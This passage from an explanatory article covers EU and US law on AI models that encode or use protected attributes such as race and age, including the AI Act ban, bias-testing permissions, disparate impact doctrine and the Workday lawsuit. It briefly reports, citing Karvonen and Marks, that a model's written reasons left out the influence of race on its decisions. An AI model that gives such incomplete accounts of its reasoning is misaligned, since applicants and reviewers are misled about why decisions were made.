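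Another case, *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), concerned Facebook's collection of data about what its users did on other websites and apps. The court held that processing falls under Article 9's rules on special category data if it can reveal sensitive information, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

Taken literally, these judgments cover attributes that are available in the data, even if no model has encoded or used them. A company that stores messages revealing a user's religion is processing sensitive data even if its chatbot ignores religion. A stored representation should also count if a probe can read the user's religion from it.

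But on that reading, almost any long text or recording would be sensitive. A partner's name nearly establishes someone's sexual orientation, while most of the cues in earlier sections are only weak evidence of an attribute. Neither judgment sets a standard for how reliable an inference has to be. The model that sorted virtual-reality players into two ethnic groups was right 70% of the time, and a court could reasonably decide either that their recordings "reveal" ethnicity or that they don't.

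The rulings matter more to a game company or a chatbot developer, whose data do not look sensitive, than to a hospital. A hospital's X-rays are already health data, and Article 9 has an exception for medical diagnosis.

A change to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would distinguish between encoding and use. Under the proposal, AI developers should try to avoid collecting special category data and remove any they find. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to prevent its disclosure or its use to produce outputs. A developer could then leave an encoded attribute in a model but would need evidence that the model didn't use it, and such evidence is hard to get. As of July 2026, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

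In areas such as employment, EU equality laws ban indirect discrimination, which means neutral-looking practices that put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them. The GDPR does not forbid unequal results as such.

### A ban that depends on the system's purpose

The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule with no exception for consent. Article 5(1)(g), in force since February 2025, bans systems that use people's biometric data to sort them by race, religion, philosophical belief, politics, sexual orientation or sex life, or by whether they belong to a trade union.

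According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list gait and typing patterns as possible sources, but exclude clothes and social media activity. The Act therefore bans systems that infer religion from a face, but not those that infer it from the content of someone's posts.

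According to the guidelines, the ban covers only systems designed to make one of these inferences. A diagnostic network that encodes race would fall outside it. A network whose diagnoses depend on race would apparently fall outside it too, because its purpose is to detect disease. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the intended inference is decisive, and questions how the ban will apply to systems that enable similar outcomes without making an explicit inference.

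In the guidelines' examples, a system that claims to detect race from a voice is banned, but one that sorts people by skin colour is not, even though skin colour can be a rough proxy for race.

The ban also has two exceptions. One covers a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own faces. A system that guesses users' politics from their photos to target political messages does not qualify, because the advertising could work without it. The other exception lets developers label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check that every ethnic group is fairly represented. Systems built solely for scientific research, like the networks Gichoya and colleagues trained to predict race, are exempt from the entire Act.

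The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the ban more broadly. Systems intended to infer other special categories, such as health, from biometric data are high-risk rather than banned, which brings extra duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that amended the Act in July 2026, left this ban unchanged but postponed many of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

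### Testing for race requires data on race

A hospital that wants to check whether its model misses more disease in one ethnic group needs data on its patients' ethnicity, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) analyses this conflict between discrimination law and data protection law, and the AI Act's original provision for resolving it, Article 10(5). That provision let only the providers of high-risk systems process special category data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias.

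The Digital Omnibus replaced it with a wider permission, Article 4a, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process special category data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for the strict-necessity condition in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

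These safeguards reduce the risk of misuse but make testing harder. A hospital can't simply send the records to an outside auditor, though it might be able to run the auditor's software itself. A correction can also stop working when the patients or equipment change, and a hospital that has deleted the data would then have to collect it again.

Even a strictly necessary test can require a lot of data. Suppose a model misses the disease in 25% of sick patients from a group that makes up 5% of all sick patients, and in 20% of the rest. The hospital would need to know the ethnicity of about 12,000 sick patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test. Many European hospitals do not record ethnicity, and Article 4a permits them to process such data but does not require patients to provide it.

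Article 4a expressly does not require users of AI systems, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must look for it under Article 10, once that duty applies. Age and sex are not special categories of data, so companies never needed Article 4a's permission to test for gaps by either one, although the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

### A proxy nobody chose

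American law has two main concepts of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and usually requires proof of intent. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company whose job requirements excluded more Black than White applicants and had no proven connection to performance. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

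A disparate impact case under Title VII can have three steps. First, the applicants show that a practice disproportionately excludes one group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicants can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's", shows how the two ideas apply to a hidden attribute. Nobody at the company chose the word as a stand-in for sex, so an applicant rejected by such a tool would struggle to prove intent. Her case would be stronger if the employer had discovered the effect and kept the tool. But in a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a decision-maker who knows about a harmful effect intends it only if they acted because of it, not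 merely in spite of it.

A job applicant who brings a disparate impact claim doesn't need to show intent or explain how the model worked. Title VII normally requires applicants to identify the specific practice that caused the unequal results, but lets them challenge a whole decision process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. This exception suits neural networks well because their parts are hard to separate. Neither disparate impact nor disparate treatment covers an attribute that a model encodes but does not use, unless the results are unequal for some other reason.

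Disparate treatment law also restricts how an employer can correct a model. Title VII forbids using different pass marks for different races in employment tests, so an employer that finds a gap between races can't lower the pass mark for one group. Erasing race from the model's internal state should be easier to defend, because the same formula applies to every candidate.

### The health-care rule and the federal retreat

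In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued 45 CFR 92.210, a regulation under the Affordable Care Act that covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a paper formula to a neural network. As issued, it bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find the tools with "input variables or factors that measure" one of these attributes, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

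That wording fits the old kidney formula, which had a race term, much better than a chest X-ray network, which receives only an image. A hospital could search its tools for race variables and never examine the network. The general ban would still apply if the network discriminated. It is less certain whether unequal error rates alone would count as discrimination, because the statute takes its definition from older civil rights laws, which courts have interpreted differently.

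In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII.

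Lending law changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed every reference to disparate impact from its main fair-lending regulation, effective July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the Bureau concluded this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. KPMG also notes that the change carries out executive-order directives.

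Under this interpretation, a lender that deliberately uses postcodes as a stand-in for race still breaks the law. But if its model combines a hundred weak cues to race and nobody notices, the Act doesn't apply, however unequal the loan decisions. The consumer group NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens federal fair-lending enforcement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's interpretation.

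State laws differ on whether AI discrimination must be intentional to be illegal. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. A Texas law that took effect on the same day bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate, under which disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

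New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited each year and to publish the results by race and sex. It sets no limit on how unequal those results may be. The audits compare selection rates or scores, so they can't show whether a model inferred anyone's race, and they don't have to cover age. Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but state auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

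### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruiting software many employers use. Mobley said its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, even though the employers do the hiring.

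In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, as reported in Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger groups in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

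Workday opposed that request on November 10, 2026, and asked the court to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The case concerns three features. One compares CVs with job postings, another measures how well applications match a job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the employers' recruiters made the decisions.

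Workday also points out that applicants reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that did not. That comparison is weak evidence that the features are harmless. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so one would expect rejections from both kinds of employer whatever the software did. A better comparison would measure how success rates varied with age among all applicants to each kind of employer.

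No one can do that directly with the data the plaintiffs obtained, because the data do not include applicants' ages. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The difficulty resembles the European one, but here the missing data could help the defendant.

An expert could estimate ages from graduation dates, but errors would distort the result. Suppose equal numbers of younger and older people apply, and a tool passes 45% of the younger applicants and 30% of the older ones. An expert who assigns 80% of each group correctly will find pass rates of 42% and 33%, so a gap of 15 points will look like nine. If the tool responds to graduation dates, the expert could instead overestimate the gap, because the dates used to sort applicants by age would also have lowered the older applicants' scores.

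The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated. It is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If the claims go to trial, the plaintiffs will have to show that using the software produced unequal results, but not that it inferred anyone's race or age. Unequal results are also difficult to show if each employer configured the software differently.

### Liability for use or for results

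Those who think liability should depend on use argue that unequal results often have innocent causes. In the earlier scan example, the model that relied only on a visible finding flagged more of one group because the disease was more common in that group. A company afraid of being sued over such a difference might take group membership into account to equalise the numbers. This is a central objection in the April 2025 executive order. Overall results can also hide wrongs to individuals, because race-based rejections in one group can offset those in another.

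One argument for liability based on results is that a rejected applicant can't inspect the model, and its written reasons may leave out the influence of race, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Another is that if the law requires intent, a company is safest when it never tests its model, since a test could produce evidence that it knew about the problem. Disparate impact law, which looks at results, gives the company a reason to test. It doesn't require equal numbers, because a company can justify a difference that reflects the needs of the job.

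Much of this disagreement comes from treating use and intent as the same thing, but a model can use race without anyone intending it. A law could ban that use regardless of intent and accept matched applications as evidence. Such a law would cover a proxy nobody chose without making every unequal result suspect. But it would miss a model that ignores race and still works poorly for one group, for instance because its training data had too few examples of that group.

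Results are therefore the better starting point for opaque models, and evidence of whether a model uses an attribute matters most in the company's defence. An employer whose tool passes older applicants far less often than younger ones should have to show that the tool measures something the job requires, and that changing only the signs of age in an application doesn't change its decisions. It is reasonable to put that burden on the employer and its software supplier, because they can test the model on altered applications and the applicant can't.
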